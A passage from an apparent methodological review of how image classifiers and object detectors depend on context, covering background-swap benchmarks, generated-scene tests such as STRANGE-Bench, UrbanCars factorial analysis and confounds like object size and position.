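The two versions seem about equally dependent on the background when their scores on composites are compared with their scores on the original photographs, but when both sets of images are composites, the version trained on nine classes has more than twice the gap of the other. Most of the 19.9-point drop in the first row occurs before the background becomes misleading. The classifiers are old and their scores are of historical interest, but using the original photographs as the baseline could cause the same mistake with any classifier.

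Using composites in both the matched and mismatched splits cancels the effect of artefacts only if they reduce accuracy equally in both, which they may not. If a rough outline makes a bird harder to recognize, the classifier may rely more on the background than it would in a clean photograph, which would make the gap between the splits too large. Artefacts also don't explain all of the drop from the originals to Mixed-Same, because a duck can be pasted into an ostrich's surroundings, which come from the right class, bird, but don't suit a duck.

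In Mixed-Rand, if all nine classes are equally likely, about one background in nine comes from the right class by chance, and the rest come from a wrong one. The gap therefore reflects both losing a helpful cue and adding a misleading one. Xiao and colleagues also made Mixed-Next, in which the background always comes from one particular wrong class.

### From two backgrounds to a thousand

An object can be slightly out of place, like a toaster in a living room, or very out of place, like a toaster on a coral reef. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduces a benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, to measure how recognition changes along this range.

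One project cut objects out of ImageNet photographs with detailed masks and inpainted the holes, with people supervising the results. This produced 1,137 backgrounds and a library of objects from 918 classes, which can be combined in about 14 million ways.

For each background, they rank object classes by their distance from the class of the object that used to be there. They take the distance from trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers (a vector) for each class, and classes that look alike to the classifier tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For classes *i* and *j* with vectors *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>*, the distance is

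*D<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 − cos(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>j</sub>*).

Two vectors have a distance of 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and average them. For a background that once contained a toaster, a waffle iron would presumably rank low and a tropical bird high.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairs. All the images on this scale are composites, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The decline also remained after statistical controls for the object's size and position and for which object and background were used. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, it remained after a further control for visible edges around the object.

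Bersch and colleagues warn against adding the difference between original photographs and the best-matched composites to this decline. That difference, like the drop from the originals to Mixed-Same, can include the effects of rescaling, insertion and leftover artefacts.

The same caution should apply to one of their own controls. They also placed each object on a black, white or noisy background, and accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. They conclude that the models benefit from natural context. This is plausible, but the comparison has an edited image on only one side, so part of the drop may come from cutting the object out. The three blank backgrounds gave similar results, which makes it less likely that a particular colour or texture was to blame. (The people in Davenport's experiments named objects more accurately on plain white than in a fitting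 scene.)

They also tested the inpainted backgrounds without any object. Six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's. Some of this success could come from traces of the object left by the inpainting, but the background is also evidence of what is missing, as a reef is for a fish.

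The steady decline in accuracy depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues used distances based on WordNet (a dictionary that arranges words by meaning) or on a language model's representation of the class names, the curves had different shapes. So the result concerns the kind of visual similarity that classifiers learn, and accuracy may change differently for a toaster that is out of place in a way only a person would notice. For a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance.

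Zlotnikov and colleagues found a different pattern when they graded backgrounds by NPMI between object categories and scene types. Their detectors did best at intermediate values and worse on both more and less typical backgrounds. This doesn't contradict the ImageNet-OOC1k result, because the two scales measure different things and detecting an object is a different task from naming it.

Their backgrounds also change less than those of Xiao and colleagues. They come from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, filtered to exclude any with detectable objects. Swapping one background for another therefore mainly changes surfaces and layout, so a drop in a detector's performance can't come from a bicycle replacing a microwave.

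In photographs with a single labelled object, the number of missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector, and false alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent. The detectors mostly missed the object entirely rather than mislabelling it. Zlotnikov and colleagues calculate these changes against unedited photographs, so the changes include the effect of pasting itself. Average precision fell to between 0.78 and 0.93 of its original level, compared with an average of 0.94 for objects that were only moved within their own photograph. The two tests use different photographs and editing steps, so we can't subtract one result from the other, but editing alone probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Zlotnikov and colleagues also report the same patterns in unedited COCO photographs when they rank objects by how well each one fits the scene.

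The choice of blank background mattered more here than in ImageNet-OOC1k. Average precision stayed at 0.95 of its original level on a solid colour but fell to 0.82 on smooth, blotchy noise. Neither background contains any context, so a result from only one of them partly reflects which blank was chosen.

### Generating the whole scene

A photograph of a toaster beside a giraffe requires either a giraffe cutout or an image generator. Gairola and colleagues chose the generator for their benchmark, STRANGE-Bench. It contains 5,523 scenes, each with a target and up to five partners, and they produced it in five stages:

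1. **Sampling.** A program picks a target and its partners from the 80 COCO categories. A typical partner must have an NPMI of at least 0.1 with the target, and an atypical one at most −0.1, or must never appear with it. The same rule applies between partners, so that a giraffe and an elephant don't form a familiar group around the toaster. If no candidate meets the rule, the program takes the closest one.
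2. **Layout and caption.** A small language model, or a rule-based program for 21 percent of the scenes, assigns each object a position and writes a caption that describes the arrangement.
3. **Rendering.** Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, draws the scene from the caption alone. SAM3, a model that outlines any object named in words, then looks for each requested object. If one is missing, the generator tries again, up to three times in total.
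4. **Audit.** Grounding DINO, a detector that also works from names, rejects scenes with extra or duplicate objects. A second audit with two other models marks any remaining extras so that they don't affect the score. It discards an atypical scene if an extra object is a common companion of something in it.
5. **Assembly.** Scenes that still lack a requested object drop out, and the larger of the typical and atypical groups is cut to the size of the smaller.

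Of 12,375 planned scenes, 44.6 percent reached the benchmark. Many scenes took more than one attempt, so the benchmark includes only about 27 percent of the 20,324 generated images. Not all the rejected images were faulty, since 6,571 scenes passed the checks and some of these were then dropped to make the groups equal in size.

This heavy filtering can introduce its own bias. A scene is kept only if SAM3 finds the toaster in it. If SAM3 is worse at finding toasters beside giraffes, the hardest atypical scenes will be missing, and the benchmark will understate the gap for other models. The audit may also favour Grounding DINO, one of the models being tested, because most scenes in which it would have reported an extra object have been removed.

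A generated pair also shows two different toasters, one beside a microwave and one beside a giraffe, perhaps under different lighting. It therefore isn't strictly a counterfactual edit, and only averages over many scenes can be compared. Gairola and colleagues checked whether object size and position differed between typical and atypical scenes. With the same number of partners, the median size differed by at most 0.66 percent of the image area, and the average position was nearly identical. Targets without partners matched less closely, and were larger in natural surroundings than in unusual ones by 3 percent of the image area.

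They also generated some of the scenes from the same captions with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With three partners, the gap grew from 7.6 to 10.6 points for the Co-DINO detector with standard training and shrank from 3.6 to 1.8 for Grounding DINO. Both gaps stayed positive, but only 67 scenes per side passed the filters, and changing the generator changed the gaps enough that their exact size on generated images deserves little weight.

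### Asking people to look at the pictures

An image generator learns from real photographs, which rarely show toasters with giraffes, so it may draw a toaster less well when the caption also mentions a giraffe. A classifier's lower score would then reflect a badly drawn toaster. One way to check is to ask people what they can see in the images.

The study with human raters described earlier tested whether targets were still recognizable in unusual scenes. Gairola and colleagues used 100 scenes with the target alone and 100 with never-seen partners, and gave the raters no boxes or suggestions. The raters' success at naming the target fell by only 1 point when the never-seen partners were present, compared with 31 points for the DINOv3 classifier with standard training. If the toasters in the unusual scenes had been unrecognizable, the raters should have missed many of them too.

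In a separate check of 330 scenes, raters judged the images on four quality criteria. The pass rates of typical and atypical scenes with the same number of partners differed by 2.2 points on average, and neither type was consistently better. Both studies used an early version of the benchmark, with a lighter audit and only one attempt per scene, so the final images are probably somewhat cleaner.

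This is good evidence against gross defects but weaker evidence against subtle ones, because people can ignore an odd texture that changes a classifier's answer. It helps a little that the same classifier, after training on photographs with extra objects pasted in, recognized the target in 96.0 percent of the unusual scenes, which shows that the images contain enough information for a classifier as well as for a person. However, some of those pasted objects came from an image generator, so the training may have made the classifier less dependent on context, more used to generated objects, or both.

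### Erasing partners from training images

Training on photographs with the microwave removed might help a classifier that is confused when the microwave is missing. Gairola and colleagues tried this approach, which they called "partner masking". They took the 35,858 of 117,266 COCO training photographs that contain exactly two labelled categories. In each one, they chose one category as the target, removed the other by inpainting, and kept only the target's label. They then fine-tuned DINOv3 on the altered collection and compared it with a standard run of the same length.

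| Measure (F1) | Standard training | Partner masking |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on generated scenes | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Gap on COCO photographs | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Score with partners never seen beside the target | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| Score on all COCO validation photographs | 80.9 | 80.1 |

The only improvement from masking is a slightly smaller gap on generated scenes. Gairola and colleagues argue that a classifier learns from the variety of other objects that appear with the target object in training, and masking reduces that variety. It adds images of toasters alone, but no images of toasters beside unfamiliar objects such as giraffes.

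The inpainting may also have contributed. In the altered photographs, invented texture always replaces an object whose label has been deleted, so a classifier could learn to associate such patches with the absence of a second label, a new shortcut that would not help on ordinary photographs. The differences are also small. The 0.4-point increase in the COCO gap may be chance, because scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points when Gairola and colleagues repeated some of their other training methods.

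Shetty and colleagues had more success with a similar method in 2018. They erased one random object at a time from training photographs, and their classifier's mAP on UnRel, a set of unusual real photographs, rose from 50 to 54. However, their classifier was much weaker to begin with. UnRel also shows objects in odd relationships more than beside objects they never normally appear with, so the method may have helped because the mismatch was milder.

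## How can dependence on objects be told apart from dependence on scene layout?

Erasing the microwave from a photograph of a toaster leaves the kitchen in place. Sorting existing photographs into splits often changes the room too, because many toaster photographs without a microwave show somewhere else, such as a dining room or a shop. A lower score on the mismatched split could then come from the missing microwave or the missing kitchen.

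A gap can appear even if the companion has no influence at all. Suppose a classifier ignores microwaves but finds 90 percent of toasters in kitchens and only 60 percent elsewhere. Suppose also that 90 of 100 toaster photographs with a microwave show a kitchen, compared with 30 of 100 without one. Then

score with a microwave = 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87

score without a microwave = 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69.

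The 18-point gap comes entirely from the rooms. It disappears if we compare kitchens only with kitchens and other places only with other places.

That comparison needs photographs of all four combinations. This example has 90, 10, 30 and 70, and the group of 10 (toasters beside microwaves outside kitchens) limits what we can learn. Groups in real collections can be much smaller. Kim and colleagues had only 9 test images of skis without a person, too few to divide again by type of scene. Researchers who want all four combinations therefore usually have to make some of the images.

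### Varying objects and layout independently

A *factorial design* varies two or more cues independently and measures every combination. For a toaster, the companion could be a microwave or a bicycle, and the setting could be a kitchen counter or a garage floor. Here are some invented accuracies:

| | Usual layout | Unusual layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual companion** | 95 | 90 |
| **Unusual companion** | 80 | 60 |

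The effect of the companion is the difference between the rows, which is 95 − 80 = 15 points in the usual layout and 90 − 60 = 30 points in the unusual one. The effect of layout is the difference between the columns, which is 95 − 90 = 5 points with the usual companion and 80 − 60 = 20 points with the unusual one.

Neither cue has a single effect, because each matters more when the other is also wrong. The size of this difference is the *interaction*:

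interaction = (90 − 60) − (95 − 80) = 15.

Starting from the layout effects gives the same number, since 20 − 5 is also 15.

Changing the companion alone lowers the score by 15 points, changing the layout alone lowers it by 5, and changing both lowers it by 35, from 95 to 60. A plain split in which both cues change together measures only the 35-point drop, and a researcher who thinks the split tests co-occurring objects would credit all of it to them. Dividing equally the 15 points that appear only when both change gives a total of 22.5 points to objects and 12.5 to layout, but this is a convention, and the four scores are more informative than any way of dividing the total.

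Editing a companion object in its usual setting measures only one of the two object effects. In this example, replacing the microwave on the kitchen counter would reveal the 15-point drop in the kitchen but not the 30-point drop in the garage. A classifier can therefore do well on edited kitchen photographs and still depend heavily on companion objects in unfamiliar places.

An interaction can appear even if the classifier has learned nothing special about the combination of companion object and layout. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence and answers "toaster" if the total is above zero. The toaster contributes 3, and the companion and the layout each contribute 2 if they are usual and −2 if they aren't. The total is 7 with both cues usual, 3 with one usual and −1 with neither. Making either cue unusual always lowers the total by 4, but the classifier fails only when both are unusual.

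One can check for this by converting each accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. In the table above, the companion's effect becomes 1.56 in the usual layout and 1.79 in the unusual one. These values are much closer to each other than 15 and 30 are, so a classifier that adds the two cues could produce most of the interaction.

### Cars, places and cows

UrbanCars, a dataset from 2023, uses a factorial design. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, assembled each image from three parts:

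1. A car stands in the centre. It is an "urban" car, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a "country" car, such as a truck or van. The classifier has to say which.
2. The background is a photograph of an urban place, such as an alley, or a country place, such as a forest road.
3. Another object stands to the right of the car. It is an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, or a country object, such as a cow.

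In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so does the co-occurring object. The two matches are independent, so both cues match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the images. The background alone is mismatched in 4.75 percent, the object alone in another 4.75 percent, and both in 0.25 percent, or 20 of the 8,000 images. The test images include all combinations equally often.

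This independence makes UrbanCars simpler than a collection of ordinary photographs. Its images of urban cars with a fire hydrant are no more likely to show an alley than those without one, whereas ordinary photographs of toasters are more likely to show a kitchen if they also show a microwave.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and reported 97.6 percent accuracy on the training mix of combinations. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower than that when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

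The starting point of 97.6 is not the score with both cues matched. It is an average over all the combinations, weighted by how common they are in training, so it already includes some mismatched images. With *M* for the fully matched score,

97.6 = 0.9025 × *M* + 0.0475 × 82.3 + 0.0475 × 86.4 + 0.0025 × 28.4,

which gives *M* ≈ 99.2. The four cells are then:

| | Background matches the car | Background points to the other type |
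|---|---|---|
| **Object matches the car** | 99.2 | 82.3 |
| **Object points to the other type** | 86.4 | 28.4 |

A mismatched object causes a drop of 12.8 points on a matching background and 53.9 on a mismatched one. A mismatched background causes a drop of 16.9 points beside a matching object and 58.0 beside a mismatched one. The interaction, which is the difference between the two drops in either pair, is 41.1 points, more than half of the 70.8-point drop when both are mismatched. Attributing that whole drop to the object would overstate the object's effect on a matching background more than fivefold.

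On the log-odds scale, the object's effect is about 3.0 on a matching background and 2.5 on a mismatched one, so the large interaction disappears and even reverses slightly. The classifier may therefore combine the car, the background and the object in a fairly simple way, with the car usually outweighing one misleading cue but not two.

UrbanCars has only two types of car and background, so a background that doesn't match the car always points to the wrong answer. This explains how accuracy can fall to 28.4 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Li and colleagues describe the mismatched images as ones where a shortcut is absent, but UrbanCars has no neutral objects or backgrounds, so it can't measure how much accuracy would fall if the cow or the forest disappeared.

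### Scoring the same answers against each cue

Another way to separate the two cues is to check how often the classifier's answer agrees with the background or the object rather than with the car. This is possible because UrbanCars uses the labels "urban" and "country" for all three.

When all combinations are equally common, a classifier that ignores the background will agree with it half the time. More generally,

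agreement with a cue = 50 + half the average effect of that cue,

with everything in percentage points. The average runs over both states of the other cue.

Li and colleagues tracked this agreement during training. After one pass through the training images, the classifier's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6 percent of validation images and with the object in 60.6 percent. The formula gives average effects of about 65 points for the background and 21 for the object. After the second pass, agreement with each was about 71 percent, which gives an average effect of roughly 42 points for each.

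So the classifier first learned to depend on the background, then came to depend less on it and more on the object. A test after the first pass would have suggested that the background mattered three times as much as the object, and a test after the second would have suggested that they mattered about equally. This order may be specific to UrbanCars, where the background fills most of the image and the object is small.

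### The background in UrbanCars is more than layout

An alley differs from a forest road in colour, texture and lighting as well as in the arrangement of its surfaces, and it may also contain bins, windows and doors. The background set excludes photographs in which a program detected people, cars or the kinds of objects used as companions, but the remaining photographs can still contain many other objects.

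UrbanCars therefore separates one chosen object from everything else around the car, but it doesn't separate layout from the remaining objects or from colours and materials. The 16.9-point drop could come from the missing buildings, the green of the trees or the shape of the road.

The backgrounds used by Zlotnikov and colleagues come closer to isolating layout, because they chose scenes without any detectable objects. But swapping a street for a meadow still changes asphalt to grass as well as the geometry. Strictly isolating layout would require changing the shape and depth of a place while keeping its materials, colours and lighting. That is hard to do with photographs, but easier with computer graphics, where the shape of a scene can be changed separately from its surfaces.

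### What happens as unusual companions are added?

Each scene in STRANGE-Bench, Gairola and colleagues' set of generated scenes, has a target and zero or more partner objects. When there are no partners, the typical and atypical scenes are supposed to differ only in their surroundings. When there are partners, the scenes differ in which objects accompany the target.

The table gives F1 for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier, and the gap in average precision for two detectors. Co-DINO had standard training on COCO, and Grounding DINO had no additional training for this test. (The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

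| Partners | DINOv3, typical | DINOv3, atypical | DINOv3 gap | Co-DINO gap | Grounding DINO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 34.3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

The DINOv3 score hardly changes as typical partners are added, but it falls with each atypical one. The detectors' gaps grow until there are two partners and then stay about the same. The sizes of these gaps aren't directly comparable with that of the DINOv3 gap because the measures differ.

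There is good evidence that DINOv3 doesn't need the usual partners in these scenes, since the classifier scores at least as well on a target alone as on one with four typical partners. The decline with unusual partners may occur because they conflict with the target, but it could have other causes.

F1 counts every object in the scene, so the score falls even when a classifier names the toaster but misses the giraffe and the surfboard beside it. However, in the comparison with human raters, which counted only the target, DINOv3 also missed many more targets beside never-seen partners.

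Crowding could also explain the drop with atypical partners, since adding objects of any kind could make each one harder to recognize. Scores barely fall in typical scenes with just as many objects, but this doesn't rule out crowding, because typical partners may help the classifier enough to offset it. Atypical partners would add to the crowding without helping, so scores would drop even if the classifier doesn't treat them as evidence against the target.

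Neutral partners, which appear with the target about as often as chance predicts, would help to tell crowding from conflict. Scores should fall with neutral partners too if crowding does the harm, but much less if conflict does. STRANGE-Bench has no neutral group, but it does have scenes designed around objects that never appear together in COCO's training images. DINOv3 scored 62.6 on these scenes, most of which have two partners and some of which have one. Its scores on ordinary atypical scenes would average about 66 for the same mix of partner numbers. The slightly lower score on the designed scenes fits the idea that more unusual partners do more harm, but this is weak evidence because more than half of the target-partner pairs in the ordinary atypical scenes never appear together in training either.

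### Do the surroundings change too?

To attribute the 40.6-point gap to partners, we would want the typical and atypical scenes to have the same surroundings. When scenes included partners, Gairola and colleagues requested captions for both kinds with the same wording, so they didn't ask for different places. But the language model that wrote the captions was given the scene's objects and also had to specify an environment, so the surroundings could still differ between the two kinds of scene.

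The resulting surroundings differ between typical and atypical scenes. Traffic lights appear in streets when shown with typical partners, but in atypical scenes they can appear in a bedroom or on a beach. Bears with typical partners appear mostly in forests and parks, but with household objects they can appear on snow or in front of a studio backdrop. Between 6 and 16 percent of the captions for atypical scenes mention an unusual context, compared with none for typical scenes.

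Unusual surroundings didn't lower the DINOv3 score in the scenes without partners, but they might still lower it when partners are present, such as a giraffe beside a toaster. The scenes without partners would show that surroundings contribute nothing to the gap with four partners only if surroundings and partners didn't interact. In UrbanCars, the effect of the background grew from 16.9 to 58.0 points when the object was also misleading.

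Separating the effects of objects and surroundings would require the two missing combinations, typical accompanying objects in unusual surroundings and atypical ones in usual surroundings. Without them, the 40.6-point gap combines the effect of atypical objects with that of whatever surroundings the generator produced for them. Most of the gap probably comes from the objects, since the surroundings matter little on their own, but the two effects can't be measured separately with these scenes.

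Surroundings can matter even when the target has no partners. Gairola and colleagues tested a second version of DINOv3 using a linear probe, which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a final layer to name the objects. This version had a gap of 10.8 points with no partners and 37.2 points with four. The fine-tuned version, which started from the same pretrained network, had no such gap when the target had no partners.

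The pretrained features therefore seem to mix the object with its surroundings in a way that fine-tuning the whole network can undo but training a new final layer can't. A result about surroundings from one version of a model may not apply to another version.

Even the scenes without partners don't isolate layout. A natural environment and an unusual one can differ in colour, light and materials. They can also contain objects outside the 80 COCO categories, such as lamps or curtains, because the programs that checked for extra objects looked only for those 80. The targets were also slightly larger in natural surroundings, which could explain some of Co-DINO's 2.9-point gap.

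### Does it matter how the objects are arranged?

The position of objects relative to each other is a separate cue from both object co-occurrence and scene layout. For example, a photo of a person on a horse and one of a person under a horse contain the same two objects, and may show the same field. If the typical split contains mostly familiar arrangements and the atypical split doesn't, the performance gap between the splits could reflect arrangement as well as co-occurrence.

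Gairola and colleagues looked for such an effect by measuring how predictable the arrangement of each pair is. In every COCO training image with both objects, they found the direction from the target to its partner and assigned it to one of eight equal sectors, like the points of a compass. They then calculated the normalized entropy

*H* = −(Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*) / log 8,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of images in sector *k*. If the partner is always in the same direction, *H* is 0. If all eight directions are equally common, *H* is 1. A microwave that is to the left of the toaster half the time and to the right the other half has an *H* of log 2 / log 8, or one third.

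The positions requested for STRANGE-Bench scenes do not take these usual arrangements into account. A classifier that relies on familiar arrangements should therefore do worst on pairs with a low *H*, because the scenes are most likely to violate their usual arrangement.

To tell dependence on objects apart from dependence on scene layout, researchers counted how often the linear probe recognized the target in scenes with one co-occurring object. They also had results from an earlier version of the benchmark.

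| Scenes | Fixed arrangement (low *H*) | Middle third | Variable arrangement (high *H*) | Correlation of *H* with recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final benchmark (221 scenes) | 81.0% | 80.2% | 71.4% | −0.09 (−0.26 to 0.09) |
| Earlier version (384 scenes) | 59.8% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.27) |

The earlier scenes follow the predicted order, but the final ones reverse it. Both 95 percent intervals (in brackets) include zero. Gairola and colleagues report no measurable effect of arrangement beyond co-occurrence.

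This is not strong evidence of no effect. The interval for the earlier scenes includes correlations as high as 0.27. The test also compares different pairs of objects, and pairs with a fixed arrangement may be easier or harder to recognize for other reasons. In the earlier version, *H* had a correlation of 0.37 with NPMI, so arrangement and co-occurrence were again partly confounded.

The scenes may also not violate the usual arrangements as assumed. The image generator received the positions only as words in a caption, and nobody checked whether the finished scenes matched the plan. A generator trained on ordinary photographs might draw a rider on top of a horse even when the caption puts the person below it. If this happened often, the test would find little dependence on layout even in a classifier that relies on the familiar arrangement.

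A better test would show the same two objects in their usual arrangement and in a different one, with the same surroundings. Gairola and colleagues suggest this as future work. The rearranged scene would also have to keep each object's size and support, because a microwave floating above a toaster is unsupported as well as unusually placed.

### Recognizing a place by its overall shape

Objects and layout are both part of what a classifier has to recognize for a scene label such as "kitchen", so the question is which of them it uses.

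In 2001, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba proposed that a scene can be recognized from its overall shape, without first identifying the objects in it. They called this shape the *spatial envelope* and described it with five properties:

- Naturalness distinguishes natural scenes from built ones, which have more straight horizontal and vertical lines.
- Openness is high when there is a visible horizon and little encloses the view.
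- Roughness describes how large and complex the main elements of the scene are.
- Expansion is the sense of depth from lines that converge in the distance, as on a long street.
- Ruggedness describes how far the ground departs from a flat plane, as in mountains.

A program can estimate how natural, open or expanded a scene is from the strength and direction of edges at different scales, and from roughly where in the image they occur. For example, it can describe a highway as built, open and strongly expanded, or a forest as natural and enclosed, without finding a car or a tree.

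The spatial envelope shows how a classifier could use layout, but measuring it doesn't isolate layout from objects. The measurement uses edges from the whole image, so a row of cabinets or a crowd of people affects it too. The envelope also seems more useful for telling a highway from a forest than for telling a kitchen from a bedroom. A kitchen and a bedroom of the same size can have nearly the same envelope, and the stove and the bed may be the clearest differences between them.

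### Object detectors inside a scene classifier

A classifier trained only on scene labels can learn to detect objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a convolutional network trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. The network classified 50.0 percent of test images correctly, so its scores are of historical interest, but the paper's tests are still useful for thinking about objects and layout.

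To find out what the units inside the network respond to, they first collected the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly and paid people online to describe what the regions had in common. In the later layers, many units responded to a particular kind of object. More units did so than in a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet's labels are objects and the scene network's labels are places.

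This establishes that the network represents objects, not how much its answers depend on them. For that, Zhou and colleagues simplified photographs until the network could no longer name the scene:

1. They took a correctly classified photograph in which people had outlined the objects and surfaces.
2. They removed the region whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene the least.
3. They repeated this until the network gave a wrong answer, to find roughly the least it needed for a right one.

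The bed remained in 87 percent of the simplified bedrooms, but a wall remained in only 28 percent and a window in 21 percent. A bookcase remained in 96 percent of the bookstores, and paintings remained in 81 percent of the art galleries. So this network could often recognize a scene from a few characteristic objects, even with much of the room missing.

The procedure finds one set of regions that is enough for a correct answer. Another set might have been enough too, so the result doesn't show that the network ignored layout. If a bed and a wall are each enough, the procedure keeps whichever gives the higher score and discards the other.

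The method used to remove regions may also have favoured objects. It worked with gradients, the changes in brightness and colour between neighbouring pixels. A plain wall has few of these, so removing it changes the image less than removing a patterned bedspread. The bed also gives some information about layout, because its perspective indicates where the floor is and how the viewer is standing.

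### Emptying a room and moving its contents

Removing the movable objects and keeping the rest of the room (the *shell*) would test layout more directly. The table lists this test and three related ones for the label "kitchen".

| Test | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the room | The movable objects disappear | The shell |
| Rearrange the objects | Their positions | The shell and the set of objects |
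| Exchange the objects | Living-room objects replace kitchen objects | The shell |
| Exchange the shell | A living room replaces the kitchen around the objects | The objects and their arrangement |

If a classifier scores lower on a kitchen emptied of its objects, it may have relied on those objects, or the room may no longer look like a kitchen to anyone. A correct answer is more informative because it has to come from what is left. But that includes tiles and lighting as well as layout, and perhaps a sink and fitted cupboards if the experimenter counts them as part of the room.

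Removing the objects from a photograph of a kitchen leaves large holes to fill, which is why Shetty and colleagues restricted their edits to small and medium-sized objects. One can reduce this problem by emptying photographs of living rooms in the same way and testing whether the classifier can still tell the two kinds of room apart. If it does better than chance, and the edits haven't left different traces in the two kinds of room, the classifier must be using something that remains in the emptied rooms.

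Rearranging the objects in a room isolates the effect of their arrangement but leaves the room's layout unchanged. Replacing them with other objects shows the effect of the objects, but only in that particular room. Layout changes while the objects stay the same only when the same objects are placed in a different room. Even then, the effect of layout is strictly isolated only if the new room has the same materials, colours and lighting.

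The last two tests belong together in a factorial design. A room with a kitchen's shell and a living room's objects has no obviously correct label, so accuracy is the wrong measure. As with UrbanCars, one can instead count how often the classifier gives a particular answer. Suppose these are the shares of rooms that it labels "kitchen" rather than "living room":

| | Kitchen shell | Living-room shell |
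|---|---|---|
| **Kitchen objects** | 90 | 70 |
| **Living-room objects** | 35 | 5 |

Swapping the objects changes the share by 55 points in the kitchen shell and 65 in the living-room shell. Swapping the shell changes it by 20 or 30 points, depending on the objects. This imaginary classifier uses both cues but depends more on the objects.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the label is supposed to mean. People may also say "kitchen" when shown a living room with a stove, a refrigerator and a sink. Researchers could show people the same rooms and compare their answers with the classifier's. If people said "kitchen" for 75 percent of the kitchen shells with living-room objects and the classifier did so for 35 percent, the difference would be better evidence that the classifier depends too much on objects than its table alone.

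## What else differs between the splits besides the context?

Toasters without a microwave often stand in a different kind of room, so layout alone can produce a gap. The toasters in one split may also be smaller, partly hidden, seen from behind or of a rarer kind. Any such difference that affects the score is a *confound*, because it changes the gap whether or not the classifier relies on the microwave. A confound can widen the gap, shrink it or reverse its sign.

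### A split that seemed to show no dependence

In 2018, Shetty and colleagues divided COCO photographs into a "Co-occur" split, with at least two objects per image, and a "Single" split, with only one. A classifier that relies on co-occurring objects should do worse on the Single split. Theirs did better there, with an mAP of 0.62 compared with 0.57 on the Co-occur split. These two numbers alone don't rule out that it depended on co-occurring objects.

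Yet this classifier often failed the object-removal test described earlier, with violation rates of 34 percent (V-min) and 24 percent (V-mean). Computer mice were the extreme case, with more than 90 percent of their images violating the V-min condition despite a high average precision of 0.88 for "mouse".

The two tests can disagree because object removal compares versions of one photograph, while the splits compare different photographs. People who photograph a single object usually make it the subject, so the target in a Single image is probably larger, more central and less hidden than in a Co-occur image. If that helps the classifier more than the absence of co-occurring objects hurts it, accuracy will be higher on the Single images.

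Dependence on context may even have contributed to the reversal, because average precision also depends on the images without the target. A Single image without a mouse shows one other object, such as a giraffe, but a Co-occur image without a mouse may show a keyboard and a monitor, which lead a context-dependent classifier to predict "mouse". These false positives lower the score on the Co-occur split, where context was supposed to raise it.

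The splits also differ in how often each category appears, which should have had the opposite effect. If images were sorted by the number of categories they contain, the average category appears in one of every 80 Single images and in at least two of every 80 Co-occur images. Average precision tends to fall as the target becomes rarer, so this should have lowered the Single score. The Single images were therefore probably easier than the 0.05 difference in scores suggests.

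Testing two classifiers on the same splits can partly cancel a difference in difficulty between the splits. Shetty and colleagues trained a second classifier on Co-occur images only, so it never saw an object alone. It scored 0.58 on the Single split and 0.55 on the Co-occur split, which were 0.04 and 0.02 lower than the first classifier's scores. The additional drop of 0.02 on Single images can't come from the photographs, which were the same for both classifiers. But rounding could account for all of it, and V-min and V-mean didn't change.

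A clearer case comes from a different task, where a model labels every pixel. The standard model outlined sidewalks much better in 258 street photographs with cars (an overlap of 0.67 with the correct area) than in 149 without (0.40). After training on images with objects erased, the model scored 0.65 and 0.46, which shrank the gap from 0.27 to 0.19. The photographs were the same, so at least part of the original gap came from the model. The remaining 0.19 could come from further dependence on cars, or the sidewalks in the photographs without cars could be harder to outline.

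### Size and position

The size of the object in the picture can differ between the splits. A toaster without a microwave beside it may fill the frame in a shop catalogue but take up one percent of a picture of a garage sale. Larger objects are usually easier to classify, so a mismatched split full of catalogue pictures makes the gap in accuracy too small, and one full of garage sale pictures makes it too large.

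In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured how much this can matter. They cut the box around the target out of ImageNet photographs, resized it, and pasted it onto an inpainted background 224 pixels wide. The background came either from the target's own photograph or from a photograph of another class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with standard training.

| Width of the target | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
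|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 84 pixels | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| 112 pixels | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

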